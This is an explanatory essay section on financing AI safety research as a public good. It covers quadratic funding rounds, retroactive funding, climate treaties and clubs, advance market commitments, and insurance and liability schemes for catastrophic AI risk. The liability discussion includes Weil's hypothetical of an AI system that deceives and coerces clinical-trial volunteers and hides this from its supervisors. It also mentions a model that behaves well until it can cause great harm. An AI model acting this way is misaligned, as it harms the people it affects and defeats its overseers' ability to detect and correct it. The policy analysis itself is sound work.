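The figures below come from *Gitcoin Grants Round 6 Retrospective*, Pasquini's *ENS x Octant Public Goods Round Results & Wrap-up* (2025), *GG24 OSS QF on Giveth Retrospective* and EtherWorld's *Ethereum Security QF Round Closes With Record 637 ETH Matching Pool* (2026).

| Round | Donors | Projects | Donations | Matching pool | Match per donated dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
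| Gitcoin round 6, 2020 | 1,526 | 695 | $227,847 | $175,000 | $0.77 |
| Gitcoin round 7, 2020 | 1,234 | 249 | About $210,000 | About $500,000 | $2.40 |
| ENS and Octant, 2025 | 744 | 103 | $28,890 | $80,000 | $2.80 |
| Gitcoin round 24, software, 2025 | 1,286 | 64 | $36,657 | $300,000 | $8.20 |
| Ethereum security, 2026 | 3,934 | 134 | Over $315,000 | 637 ETH (over $1 million) | Over $3 |

In most of these rounds, donors mainly decided how to spend somebody else's money. In Gitcoin's 2025 software rounds, the average donor gave about $29 and directed about $233 of the match. This makes participation attractive but also increases the reward for fraud.

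The Ethereum security round is the closest of these to a fund for AI safety research, because it paid for specialist work that prevents harm. Its organisers gave recognised security experts four times the usual weight, and 172 of the 200 experts took part. They also discounted contributions from connected donors and limited each project to 5% of the pool. Four of the 134 projects still received about a sixth of the money, and several of the ten best-funded projects belonged to the same organisation. One sponsor provided about 78% of the pool.

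The security round's organisers found clusters of fake accounts and donors who recycled the same money, and excluded them from the match. EtherWorld, a media partner of one of the organisers, does not report how much money was involved. In Gitcoin's 2025 software rounds, staff found fake donors who had passed the identity checks, but removing them made no practical difference once the discount for connected donors applied.

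Even without fraud, donors may not choose the projects that matter most. *Mapping Problems to Capital*, an analysis of Gitcoin's round 24, found that quadratic funding did not reliably support work that takes a long time, requires a lot of coordination or is hard to explain. *GG24 Interop Round Retrospective* found that the method was good at discovering tools that people use directly but weaker at funding technical standards and less visible infrastructure. Research on rare AI catastrophes could be at a similar disadvantage.

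By round 24, quadratic funding was only one of six methods Gitcoin used. In 2026 Gitcoin decided to end its grants programme. In *Q1 2026 Budget Report*, its head of operations, MathildaDV (2026), announced a replacement that aims to match donations one to one. A participant in the forum discussion *GG24 Domains and Gitcoin Matching Pre-Ratification* said that few customers had wanted quadratic funding and that Gitcoin had been spending $300,000 to $1 million a month on its product and operations, with almost no revenue. At that rate, a month's running costs could exceed a round's entire matching pool.

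### Paying for past work

Retroactive funding rewards projects after they have produced results. Optimism, another blockchain organisation, asks selected voters to judge how useful completed projects have been and to divide a fixed pool of money among those projects. The voters do not spend their own money, and they can look at evidence of what each project achieved instead of relying on its promises.

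*Evaluating Voting Design Vulnerabilities for Retroactive Funding* (Yu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) compared the voting rules Optimism had tried. Each voter receives the same number of tokens to distribute. Under quadratic voting, a project's share of the pool depends on the sum of the square roots of the tokens it receives. Under mean or median voting, it depends on the average or the middle vote.

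Two voters can gain under quadratic voting by exchanging support. Suppose each has 100 tokens and cares about a different project. If they vote separately, each project gets a score of √100 = 10. If both split their tokens equally between the two projects, each project gets 2√50, or about 14.1, which is higher by a factor of √2. But each voter has to trust the other to keep the agreement. Yu and colleagues therefore suggest changing the voters regularly, though this could remove people with useful expertise.

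In mean voting, if the organiser ignores voters who give a project nothing, opponents can lower its average by giving it almost nothing. If eight voters give a project an average of 50 tokens, two opponents can cut the average to 40 this way. Counting everyone's zeros solves this problem. The median can change more abruptly. If four votes are close to zero and four are 100, the median is about 50, but one more vote near zero brings it down to almost zero. Counting everyone's zeros would not help, because most voters support only a few projects, so many medians would be zero.

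Yu and colleagues simulated these rules 10,000 times with 133 voters and 374 projects. They scored attacks organised by projects on a scale where 0 means that the attack changed nothing. The attacks scored about 0.25 under quadratic voting and over 9,000 under mean and median voting. But the attacks differed between rules, so these scores don't show that quadratic voting is thousands of times safer. Under quadratic voting, supporters split their votes between the colluding projects, while under the other rules they gave as little as possible to rival projects. The simulations also assumed that nobody could vote under several names.

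Researchers usually need money before they have results, so some organisers combine advance funding with payments for results. *GG24 Public Goods Tooling Development Round* describes a Gitcoin round in which three judges estimated each project's share of the total value created. The organisers multiplied that share by the total money raised, then subtracted what the project had already received. For example, if the round raised $100,000 and the judges credited a project with 20% of the value, the project could claim up to $5,000 more if it had received $15,000 in advance, or up to $20,000 if it had received nothing.

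## Treaties, clubs and joint purchase commitments between countries

Most of the mechanisms described so far rely on an organiser who can hold participants to what they have signed. Sovereign states are harder to bind because a government can refuse a treaty, sign it and later withdraw, or stay in and stop paying, and usually no court can prevent this. A treaty therefore has to be self-enforcing, which means that each member must do better by keeping to it than by leaving.

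### Why stable treaties tend to be small

*Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994) concluded that self-enforcing treaties achieve little when many countries share the resource. Research of this kind tests whether a treaty is stable, meaning that no member would gain by leaving and no outsider would gain by joining. Economists first applied this test to price-fixing cartels. In these models, members choose the effort that is best for them jointly, and each outsider chooses what is best for itself.

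Suppose there are ten identical countries. Each unit of effort a country makes is worth 1 to each of them, and an effort of e costs the country that makes it e²/2. A country acting alone stops at an effort of 1, because any further effort would cost it more than it gains. Members of a treaty count one another's benefits too, so in a treaty of three, each makes an effort of 3.

| Members | Effort per member | Total effort | Net gain of each member | Net gain of each outsider |
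|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 10 | – | 9.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 12 | 10 | 11.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 16 | 11.5 | 15.5 |
| 4 | 4 | 22 | 14 | 21.5 |
| 9 | 9 | 82 | 41.5 | 81.5 |
| 10 | 10 | 100 | 50 | – |

A treaty of three countries is stable. A member that left would still have a net gain of 11.5, and an outsider that joined would see its net gain fall from 15.5 to 14. All ten countries would be far better off in a treaty of ten, but then any one of them could raise its net gain from 50 to 81.5 by leaving, because it would save 49.5 in costs and lose only 18 in benefits.

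Doubling the value of effort quadruples every net gain in the table, but the stable treaty still has three members, so countries forgo more when there is more to gain from cooperation. With a hundred countries, a treaty of three would raise total effort from 100 to 106, when the efficient total is 10,000. Nordhaus calls this the "small coalition paradox". He also considers allowing several treaties at once. Ten identical countries would then form five pairs and reach a fifth of the efficient level of effort.

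These numbers depend on the assumptions, but the pattern is common. The review in *Formation of international environmental agreements and payoff allocation* (Grabisch, Parilina and colleagues, 2026) reports that stable treaties typically have two or three members, and at most four when both costs and benefits are quadratic. *Self-Enforcing Environmental Agreements and International Trade* shows that they can be significantly larger if countries trade with one another and the signatories set their policies first. But large treaties may not achieve much. In one model that Grabisch and colleagues review, they are stable only when they include countries that contribute little. Cheaper technology can also support larger treaties, and Karp and Simon calculate the smallest cost reduction that would support a treaty of any given size.

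The ten countries could also agree that the treaty lapses unless all of them ratify it. A refusal would then cost a country 40.5, so all ten would sign. But if one country refused, the other nine would get 41.5 each by going ahead without it and only 9.5 by giving up. A country that foresees they would go ahead has no reason to sign.

A penalty for leaving is more dependable if members are willing to impose it. Grabisch and colleagues find that such a penalty can increase the number of countries in a stable treaty. In the example, a penalty of 1.5 is enough to keep four countries in the treaty, while keeping all ten requires a penalty of 31.5.

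### When the danger itself acts as the sanction

A threshold good needs no penalty for free riding if every contribution is necessary. In *Climate negotiations under scientific uncertainty*, Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg (2012) tested whether this could make a climate treaty work. They put students in groups of ten and gave each student twenty chips to contribute or withhold. Ten of the chips cost €0.10 each to contribute, and the other ten cost €1 each. Every chip contributed paid €0.05 to each member of the group. If the group contributed fewer than 150 chips, each member lost €15. Players could propose targets and announce pledges beforehand, but neither was binding.

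When players knew the threshold, most groups reached it. If the others have given 135 chips, a player who gives the last 15 spends €6 and avoids a loss of €15, so free riding would leave that player worse off. Uncertainty about the size of the loss made little difference.

In other groups the threshold was equally likely to be anywhere between 100 and 200 chips, and players contributed so little that disaster was practically certain. Each chip beyond the hundredth lowered the chance of disaster by one percentage point. Counting the €0.05 payment, that was worth about €0.20 to the player who gave the chip and €2 to the group. The group would have done best by contributing everything, but no player had a selfish reason to contribute a €1 chip.

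By the same arithmetic, a player has a reason to give €1 chips only if the range of possible thresholds is narrower than about 16 chips. In a 2014 experiment, *Sensitivity of collective action to uncertainty about climate tipping points*, Barrett and Dannenberg varied the range and found that behaviour differed sharply above and below such a cutoff. Nobody knows how much AI safety research would be enough to prevent a catastrophe, or whether there is any such threshold, so states are in a position like that of the groups that failed.

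### A mechanism for countries with private costs

In Barrett's model, countries know one another's costs, but in real negotiations a government can exaggerate how much a policy would hurt it, especially politically. In *A Mechanism Design Approach to Climate Agreements*, Martimort and Sand-Zantman (2013) ask what a treaty can achieve when each country alone knows its own costs and is free to stay out.

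In the model, a share α of the benefit of a country's effort goes to that country, and the rest is spread over the world. An effort of e costs e²/(2θ), where θ is the country's efficiency at making that effort. Acting alone, a country makes an effort of αθ, called business as usual. The efficient effort is θ. An international agency can observe effort, for example by satellite, but not θ, so it has to offer every country the same list of options.

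Countries can free ride on a treaty in two ways. They can sign but exaggerate their costs so that they do less work, or they can refuse to sign and still benefit from what the others do. Preventing the first makes the second worse. To discourage efficient countries from exaggerating, the treaty has to charge those that claim high costs, and countries whose costs really are high may then refuse to sign.

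Under the best possible treaty, all but the most efficient countries do less than the efficient amount. The least efficient pay into a common fund, which is used to reward the more efficient ones for doing more. When a large share of the benefit from a country's effort stays within that country, some of the least efficient countries make no extra effort. They pay exactly what the others' extra effort is worth to them, so they are indifferent between signing and refusing. Because effort can vary continuously, the treaty can secure part of the efficient effort, whereas in Mailath and Postlewaite's theorem a project is either carried out or not.

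#### A menu with two options

The optimal schedule of payments is complicated, but a menu of two options comes close to it. Suppose 85% of the benefit stays at home and the countries' efficiency is spread evenly between 1 and 2. Each country chooses one of these:

1. Pay 0.012 into the fund and carry on as usual.
2. Pay 0.247 and receive 0.15 for each unit of effort, which is what a unit is worth to the rest of the world.

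The least efficient 70% of countries choose the first option and the other 30% choose the second. The most efficient country makes an effort of 2 and receives 0.30, so it gains 0.05 from the fund before counting its costs. The payments cover the subsidies, and the agency doesn't have to ask countries about their costs.

Martimort and Sand-Zantman report that world welfare is less than 2% lower under the menu than under the optimal treaty. In a second example, where 65% of the benefit stays at home, they report a loss of 10.7%, although their formulas imply only about 2%. These percentages understate the menu's shortfall, because most of the welfare would exist without any treaty. By their formulas, the menu achieves about four-fifths of the optimal treaty's improvement on business as usual in both examples.

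The menu also still works when a large country joins but is reluctant to do much. That country takes the first option, and the dividing line between the two groups stays where it was. A companion paper, *Solving the Global Warming Problem* (Martimort and Sand-Zantman, 2012), improves the menu by setting the subsidy somewhat below the full value to other countries. Efficient countries then do a little less, but the fund needs less money and reluctant countries are easier to keep.

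#### What happens without commitment

These results assume that a single refusal ends the treaty and returns everyone to business as usual. If the others would go ahead anyway, a country that refuses keeps the benefits and saves its payment. No country then has a reason to pay in, so there is no money for subsidies. Martimort and Sand-Zantman prove that business as usual is the only possible outcome in this case.

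At the other extreme, members could threaten to stop all effort if anyone refused. This would make full efficiency possible, but the threat isn't credible because carrying it out would hurt the members themselves. Real treaties sometimes include a weaker condition. The Kyoto Protocol, the 1997 climate treaty, took effect only after countries responsible for 55% of the industrialised world's emissions had ratified it.

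### Matching

One state can encourage another to give by promising to add to its contribution. In the earlier example of a research fund, the first two developers gain 6√F and 4√F from a fund of size F. If they are states and act separately, the first pays 9 and the second nothing. The efficient fund for the two of them is 25. Matching can reach it in three steps:

1. The first state promises to add $1.50 for every dollar the second gives.
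2. Each dollar from the second state now adds $2.50 to the fund, so it keeps giving until the fund reaches 25.
3. The second state has then paid 10 and the first 15.

The first state's net gain rises from 9 to 15, but the second state's falls from 12 to 10. The second state was better off as a free rider, so it would like to announce in advance that it will never contribute. If the first state believes this, it goes back to paying 9 alone.

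The right rate also depends on how much the other state benefits from the fund. If the second state gained only 2√F, then at a fund of 9 each dollar it gave would bring it only 83 cents of benefit, even with the promised $1.50. It would give nothing, and the first state would again pay for everything.

Quadratic funding uses a similar idea, but its match comes from an outside sponsor, while the match between states comes from governments that also want the others to pay. *Global Public Goods*, a presentation by the economist Todd Sandler (2023), suggests bringing about matching through assessment schemes, such as the United Nations' peacekeeping assessments.

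### Refunding from a common fund

In a refunding scheme, countries pay into a fund first and earn the money back through their own effort. It works like the second option in the menu, offered to everyone. Suppose 40% of the benefit of effort stays at home and efficiency is again spread evenly between 1 and 2:

1. Every country pays 0.9 into the fund.
2. Each country chooses its effort, and an agency measures it.
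3. The fund pays 0.6 per unit of effort, the value of that unit to the rest of the world.

| Efficiency of the country | Refund | Net gain with the fund | Net gain if the treaty collapses | Net gain outside while others continue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.98 |
| 1.5 | 0.9 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 1.02 |
| 2 | 1.2 | 1.00 | 0.52 | 1.06 |

Every country makes the efficient effort, the fund pays out exactly what it collects, and all the countries prefer this to no treaty. A market in which each country must make an effort of 1.5 or pay others to exceed that level leads to the same result.

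The scheme stops being fully efficient once more than half of the benefit stays in the contributing country. The gains from cooperation are then too small to compensate the least efficient countries for what they pay, so they refuse to join, which is the situation the menu was designed for.

The last column of the table shows a more serious problem, which is that every country does better outside the treaty if the others would continue without it. Even a country that has signed may refuse to pay if payment is due only after it has chosen its effort. Martimort and Sand-Zantman study a repeated version in which one refusal to pay ends the treaty. In this example, the efficient scheme survives only if countries weight the next period's gains at least five-sixths as heavily as the current period's. Collecting the money before countries choose their effort makes refusal to pay a much smaller problem.

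David Bradford proposed a related scheme in which an international agency uses voluntary contributions to buy emissions cuts beyond business as usual. All countries gain once the agency has the money, but as Martimort and Sand-Zantman point out, Bradford says little about who should provide it.

### Climate clubs

Nordhaus's climate club uses trade penalties to get countries to join a climate agreement. Members agree on a minimum domestic price for carbon dioxide, such as $25 a tonne, which they can reach through a tax or tradable permits. They charge the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. A small tariff can benefit the countries that impose it, so members can gain by carrying out the threat.

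Nordhaus tested the idea in a model of 15 countries and regions. In one example, the target price is $25, the other high-income countries have joined, and the United States is deciding whether to join. The figures are in billions of dollars a year, at 2011 prices.

| Tariff on outsiders | US net benefit if it joins | US net benefit if it stays out | Advantage of joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1.2 | 7.0 | −8.2 |
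| 4% | 35.5 | −8.6 | 44.1 |

Without a tariff, joining would raise the United States' cost of cutting emissions from $0.3 billion to $11.9 billion and reduce its climate damage by only $3.4 billion. With the tariff, staying out would cost the United States $15.6 billion in trade, while joining would bring in $36.7 billion because it could then tax imports from the countries still outside. That $36.7 billion gain would shrink as other countries joined. If all the others were already members, staying out would cost the United States about $10 billion a year at a 2% tariff.

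Nordhaus simulated 44 combinations of four carbon prices and eleven tariff rates, from 0% to 10%.

| Target price per tonne | Result |
|---|---|
| Any, with no tariff | No region joins |
| $12.50 or $25 | The club achieves all the possible gains at tariffs of 3% or more |
| $50 | The club achieves nearly all the possible gains at tariffs of 5% or more |
| $100 | Some regions stay out even at 10% |

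At medium tariffs, the average global carbon price is lower when the club's target is $100 than when it is $50, because so many countries prefer to pay the tariff rather than join. With few members, the penalty is also weaker, since it applies only to trade with them. Across all combinations with a tariff, Canada joins in 88% of cases, the European Union in 83%, China in 63%, India in 53% and South Africa in 45%. Countries whose production emits a lot of carbon are the most reluctant to join.

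In the model, with a $50 target and a 6% tariff, two regions stay out, and the loss from distorted trade is $0.7 billion, compared with a gain of $228 billion from the club. But Nordhaus assumes that outsiders do not retaliate. He also rules out payments between members, because a majority could overturn any agreed division of the gains in favor of one that gave it more. The tariffs would conflict with existing trade law, so he proposes amending it to permit them and to forbid retaliation.

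A later model suggests that much higher tariffs may be necessary. Bourany (2024) finds that the best club sets a carbon tax of $110 a tonne for members and a 50% tariff on goods from outsiders. Every country joins except Russia, Saudi Arabia, Nigeria and Iran, which all produce fossil fuels. The ideal tax would be $130 without free riding. A 50% tariff would be much harder to introduce than a 3% one and would carry a larger risk of retaliation.

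### The Montreal Protocol and climate treaties

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which phases out chemicals that damage the ozone layer, combines a trade penalty with a common fund. Its members may not trade in the controlled chemicals with countries outside the treaty. Since 1990, richer members have paid into a fund that covers the extra costs of developing countries. Every member of the United Nations has ratified the treaty. Sandler lists the ozone layer among the successes in supplying global public goods, and climate change among the failures.

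The economics were also much easier. In 1988 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that the controls would cost the United States about $21 billion. It valued the benefits to Americans at about $3.6 trillion with the treaty in force, and at more than $1.3 trillion even if the United States acted alone. A country in this position has little reason to wait for others. A few companies made most of the chemicals, and substitutes were in development, so negotiators could identify who had to change and what they had to stop making.

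Greenhouse gases come from nearly every part of the economy, and most of the benefit of a country's cuts goes to other countries. The Kyoto Protocol had no trade penalty for countries that stayed out and no effective way to make members comply. The United States never ratified it, and Canada withdrew. The Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target, which makes it easy to join but also easy to promise little. The United States has since withdrawn from it.

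#### Europe's carbon border charge

The European Union has gone further than anyone else in linking trade to carbon prices. Its carbon border adjustment mechanism charges importers for the emissions from making particular goods, so that foreign producers face the same carbon cost as European ones, but it is not a club in Nordhaus's sense. It covers steel, cement, aluminium, fertilisers, electricity and hydrogen, according to Reuters' *EU agrees to expand and strengthen carbon emissions border levy* (2026). On 1 December 2026 the EU's member states and the European Parliament provisionally agreed that from January 2028 it would also cover 417 products made further down the supply chain, according to The News International's *EU Council and Parliament reach deal to expand carbon border fee* (2026).

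Nordhaus expected charges of this kind to do little to make countries join a climate agreement, because most emissions come from producing things that are not exported. The United States, for example, exports less than 1% of the electricity it generates. The European charge still gives exporting countries one reason to price carbon. Importers can deduct a carbon price already paid abroad, so a government with its own carbon tax keeps money that would otherwise go to Europe. Extending the charge to more products strengthens this incentive, but it still applies only to what a country sells to Europe.

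Countries in the Global South have objected since the scheme began in 2023. *The EU's Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM)* (Sustainable Global Supply Chains Report, 2026) reports that India and South Africa have repeatedly criticised the EU for acting unilaterally, and that critics widely consider it unfair to impose Europe's carbon price on poorer countries. The dispute resurfaced at the 2025 climate conference in Brazil. A tariff on everything a country exports would probably provoke more opposition than this charge, which covers only a few goods.

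### Advance market commitments

An advance market commitment is a promise to buy a product that doesn't exist yet or isn't made in sufficient quantity. When governments are the main customers, they can wait until a company has paid for research and a factory, then press for a price that covers only the cost of production. A company that expects this will not invest. If donors bind themselves to a higher price beforehand, the company can count on recovering its investment, and the donors pay nothing if it fails to deliver the product.

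The best-known case is a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. Five governments and the Gates Foundation committed $1.5 billion, with Italy giving $635 million, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the foundation $50 million each. The scheme opened in 2009 and worked like this:

1. Donors set a target of 200 million doses a year and published the standard a vaccine had to meet.
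2. A manufacturer agreed to supply a share of that target for ten years and became entitled to the same share of the $1.5 billion.
3. It received $7 a dose at first, half of it from the donors' fund.
4. Once its share of the fund ran out, it had to keep supplying at no more than $3.50 a dose.

GSK and Pfizer each agreed in 2010 to supply 30 million doses a year, or 15% of the target. This entitled each company to $225 million, enough to top up the price of about 64 million doses, roughly a fifth of what it had to deliver. The long supply obligation stopped the companies from taking the subsidy and then raising the price. They received the subsidy only for vaccines that countries ordered.

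*Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) reports that three vaccines have been developed and more than 150 million children immunised, saving an estimated 700,000 lives. How much of this the commitment caused is disputed. GSK and Pfizer had nearly finished developing their vaccines before the scheme began and could expect large sales in rich countries. The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières criticised the scheme as a subsidy to profitable companies and said the price was still too high. The third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, arrived about a decade later and was cheaper.

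Kremer and colleagues accept that the scheme targeted a product close to completion, and they think its main effect was to get factories built sooner. They compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which had no such commitment and reached children in poor countries more slowly. However, Kremer helped develop the idea of these commitments, and one comparison between two different vaccines cannot settle the question. The case reasonably supports using a commitment to expand production, but it is weak evidence that one can bring about an invention that is still far off.

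An advance commitment also does not reduce free riding between governments. Many countries that benefited from progress against the disease gave nothing to the fund.

### What these designs need, and what safety research offers

| Design | What someone must be able to check | What holds states to it | Fit with AI safety research |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matching | Money paid | A binding promise | Good for grants to a common fund |
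| Refunding | Effort | Payment in advance | Spending is measurable, useful effort much less so |
| Club | Whether a country meets a common standard | A trade penalty that members gain by imposing | Possible for a spending rule or required tests |
| Advance commitment | A finished result | A contract with the supplier | Good for tools with a clear specification |
| Threshold treaty | Whether contributions reach a known level | The loss that follows failure | Poor, because nobody knows the level |

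Safety research is harder to measure than carbon dioxide, which is the same everywhere, because an hour of research may produce a great deal or nothing. A refund for each dollar spent would encourage states to relabel capabilities work as safety work, and Blomquist and colleagues describe several kinds of research in which the two are hard to separate. A fund that makes its own grants avoids this problem because states only have to pay into it, and payments are easy to check. Matching therefore suits safety research better than refunding.

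A buyer who pays for results doesn't have to measure effort, but must describe the result before anyone has achieved it. This may be feasible for a monitoring tool that must catch a given share of planted sabotage attempts, or for a set of evaluations that works on models from several developers. The monitoring tool's developers could still tune it to the test. The vaccine buyers had a safeguard against this kind of problem, since regulators could check the product in clinical trials and countries could decline to order it. No buyer can yet write a specification for exploratory research on rare catastrophes, so this work will still need grants.

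A club needs a sanction that its members are willing to use. The states that host the main AI developers and chip makers control technology that others want. If these states imposed a levy on developers, they could use that control to keep outsiders from undercutting it. They would also need to verify what each member's developers do, which is harder than checking a tariff schedule.

One of Barrett's results is less discouraging because there are few of these states. A stable treaty of three countries achieves little in a world of ten, but if only three states could do the work, the treaty would include all of them. They would still choose the amount of work that was best for them as a group and ignore the benefit to other countries, unless those countries paid them to do more.

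## Insurance premiums as a price on catastrophic AI risk

A levy on AI developers could raise money for research and also give developers a reason to make their models safer, if each developer's payment rose and fell with the danger it created. Insurance premiums work this way, because a driver with a record of accidents pays more than a careful one. The case for charging developers in advance begins with a weakness in the usual remedy, which is to sue after the harm.

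### Why lawsuits cannot deter the largest harms

The threat of a lawsuit encourages care because companies expect to pay for harm they cause. This incentive is weaker for a company that could cause more harm than its assets would cover. Such a company is called judgment-proof.

Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets, and its next model has a 0.1% chance of causing $1 trillion of damage. The expected harm, which is the probability multiplied by the loss, is $1 billion. But a court can take no more than $50 billion, so the developer's own expected loss is $50 million. Halving the risk would reduce the expected harm by $500 million but save the developer only $25 million, so the developer would turn down a $100 million precaution that halved it.

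Once damages would bankrupt a company, it also has no financial reason to care how much larger the harm is, as the law professor Gabriel Weil explains in *Your AI Breaks It?*. This developer would lose the same $50 billion in a $10 trillion disaster. COVID-19 caused losses on that scale, costing the United States $16 trillion according to an estimate cited by Oxford Law Blogs (2025). The article points out that someone might use AI to spread a more destructive virus. It suggests making all the leading developers jointly liable for whatever one of them cannot pay, which would give them a reason to watch one another. However, five developers with $50 billion each could still pay only a quarter of a $1 trillion loss.

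In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil* (2024), Weil gave a more extreme example. A company has a 50% chance of making $100 billion and a one-in-a-million chance of destroying the world. Its expected profit is $50 billion. US regulators value a life at roughly $10 million, so the expected harm from a one-in-a-million risk of killing eight billion people is $80 billion. The gamble is excellent for the company even though the expected harm to the world exceeds the expected profit.

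Research on environmental damage supports the theory. Trout cites studies that found strong evidence that judgment-proof companies take too little care, and a study of drilling that suggests compulsory insurance can help.

An insurance premium makes the developer pay for the risk before anything goes wrong. An insurer with a 0.1% chance of owing $1 trillion has to charge at least $1 billion to break even. If the insurer can see that the developer has halved the risk, it can halve the premium. The cover has to be compulsory, because no developer would voluntarily pay $1 billion to avoid an expected loss of $50 million.

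Private insurers could not provide it anyway. Trout estimates that even the largest companies can buy no more than about $20 billion of liability cover, and that US property and casualty insurers together have about $1.1 trillion of spare capital for all the risks they cover. Investors could supply some more. AI Frontiers' *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (2026) proposes catastrophe bonds, whose investors earn a high return but lose their money if a defined disaster occurs. If five developers paid about $10 million a year each, the bonds might at first provide $350 million to $500 million of cover, less than a thousandth of a $1 trillion loss.

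### Trout's indemnity programme

Trout (2024), in *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, proposes that the state provide the cover instead. The state would indemnify developers, meaning that it would promise to pay the damages they owed after a catastrophe. In return it would charge them a premium, called an indemnity fee. The programme would work as follows:

1. The government sets a threshold for effective compute, which is the number of calculations used to train a model, adjusted for how efficient the training methods are.
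2. Any developer that trains a model above the threshold has to join and pay a fee for each training run.
3. A government agency, such as the Department of Homeland Security, estimates how bad each kind of disaster would be.
4. Experts and developers estimate how likely each disaster is, in a survey that rewards honest answers.
5. The government uses these estimates to set a scale of fees that rises with effective compute, and keeps it until the next survey, perhaps a year later.

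The state would spend some of the income on safety research. Trout also wants the programme to have an expiry date, or a schedule for returning more of the risk to private companies, so that it does not last longer than it is needed.

Governments already bear much of this risk without charging for it. They cannot credibly promise to abandon the victims of a great disaster or let a vital industry collapse, so companies can take risks expecting a rescue. With a fee, developers would pay for protection they already partly have. Trout prefers a direct indemnity to state support for private insurers because the government could then set the developers' incentives itself.

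#### Who is liable, and for how much

The programme needs a rule about who owes the damages. Trout supplies one in a companion paper, *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024), which covers events that cause a catastrophe or easily could have. Lawmakers would define these events by criteria such as the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, or damage to critical infrastructure. For such events, the developer's liability would be:

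- strict, so that victims would not have to prove that the developer was careless;
- exclusive, so that victims would sue the developer and not, for example, the hospital or bank that used its model;
- capped at a fixed amount.

Trout assigns liability to developers because they can usually prevent the harm most cheaply. Exclusive liability also reduces litigation and lets insurers commit more money to each developer, because insurers do not have to cover several companies for the same accident.

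Even without a cap, developers' assets limit what victims can collect. Trout argues that a cap well above those assets, combined with compulsory insurance, would make developers pay for more of the risk than they do now. Trout thinks raising the cap far beyond about $200 billion would lead them to build fewer models without making each one much safer. Weil (2024) rejects such caps in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, arguing that they make sense only if liability is meant to compensate victims rather than prevent catastrophes.

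#### What the fee depends on

In the 2024 proposal, Trout criticises the fees that the US government charged nuclear operators for a similar indemnity. The fees depended only on a plant's maximum power, so operators could not lower them by running the plant more carefully.

A fee that depends on effective compute could have the same fault. Trout's sample survey question is about how likely a disaster is "for an AI trained on compute x", and it doesn't name a developer. If everyone who used the same amount of compute paid the same fee, a developer could lower its fee by training a smaller model but not by taking more precautions with a large one. A developer that paid for safety research would lower its rivals' fees as much as its own, which would bring back free riding. To reward a single company's precautions, the experts would have to judge each company separately and know a good deal about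 what happens inside it.

### Weil's damages for near misses

Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that developers pay punitive damages, on top of compensation, for accidents that could easily have been catastrophes. Nobody can collect damages after an uninsurable catastrophe, so the developer would pay for the risk when a smaller accident revealed it.

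His main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky drug. It has trouble finding volunteers, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part and hides this from its supervisors. A hundred of them suffer harm worth $100,000 each, so compensation totals $10 million. The court also finds that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the hundred victims receives another $20 million.

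Weil's *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages* gives the general formula. A victim's punitive damages are

S = N × (Cₚ/Cₜ) × (Eₚ/Eₐ).

N is the catastrophic harm that a reasonable developer would have expected when it trained or deployed the model. Cₚ is the victim's compensation, and Cₜ is all the compensable harm expected from the model. Eₚ measures how far precautions against this victim's injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe. It is 1 if halving such injuries would halve that risk, and 0.2 if halving them would reduce it by only 10%. Eₐ is the average of this measure over all the injuries.

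Suppose half of the trial's victims were harmed by the deception, with an Eₚ of 1, and the other half by an ordinary dosing error, with an Eₚ of 0.2. The average Eₚ is 0.6, so each victim of the deception receives about $33 million and each victim of the dosing error about $7 million. The total is still $2 billion. Without this weighting, a developer might concentrate on preventing the small accidents that lead to lawsuits and do nothing about the large risk.

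The result depends on whether Cₜ means expected or actual harm. If the developer had thought an accident like this only 10% likely, the expected compensable harm would be $1 million, not $10 million, and the formula would give total punitive damages of $20 billion. A 10% chance of paying $20 billion is an expected bill of $2 billion, which matches the risk. Weil suggests that courts could simply use the harm that actually occurred. The award would then be $2 billion, and the developer's expected bill before the accident would be only $200 million.

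#### Trout's objections and Weil's answers

Trout raises four objections to this scheme in the 2024 proposal. Weil has addressed most of them in work responding to other critics.

One objection is that the scheme would require an unprecedented change in the law. US courts award punitive damages only for malicious or reckless conduct, and the constitutional right to due process limits how far those damages can exceed compensation. In the clinical trial, they are 200 times the compensation. *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, a summary of Weil's paper, adds that no court has based punitive damages on harm that did not occur. Weil accepts that these are serious barriers but says legislatures could change the rules, and notes that some precedents allow high multiples. Trout's programme would also need legislation, so the need for new law is not in itself a reason to prefer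 it. But the due process part of the objection stands, because a statute cannot remove a constitutional limit.

Trout also expects near misses to be hard to find. Weil agrees, in *The limits of liability* (2024), that the scheme fails for dangers that give no warning. The fewer near misses there are for each catastrophe, the smaller the loss that damages can reflect. If a company and its insurers can pay at most $20 billion and there are 1,000 near misses for every catastrophe, damages can reflect a loss of up to $20 trillion. With ten near misses, the limit is $200 billion. A model that behaved well until it could do enormous harm might produce no near misses. Trout's fee has a clear advantage here because the developer pays it whether or not anything has gone wrong.

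The remaining two objections concern accuracy. Trout expects courts to make erratic estimates that leave out much of the available information, which would send developers a confusing signal. A developer might find good lawyers a safer investment than safety research. Weil replies that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on some estimate of its size, and that a jury knows more than a regulator because it has seen how the model failed. He also thinks large errors by juries are acceptable as long as juries are right on average.

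Bankruptcy weakens this last reply. Suppose juries are equally likely to award nothing or $4 billion when the correct figure is $2 billion. A developer with $10 billion expects to pay $2 billion, but one with $3 billion expects to pay only $1.5 billion, because it cannot pay the larger award in full. Random errors therefore make any company that the larger awards would bankrupt pay too little on average.

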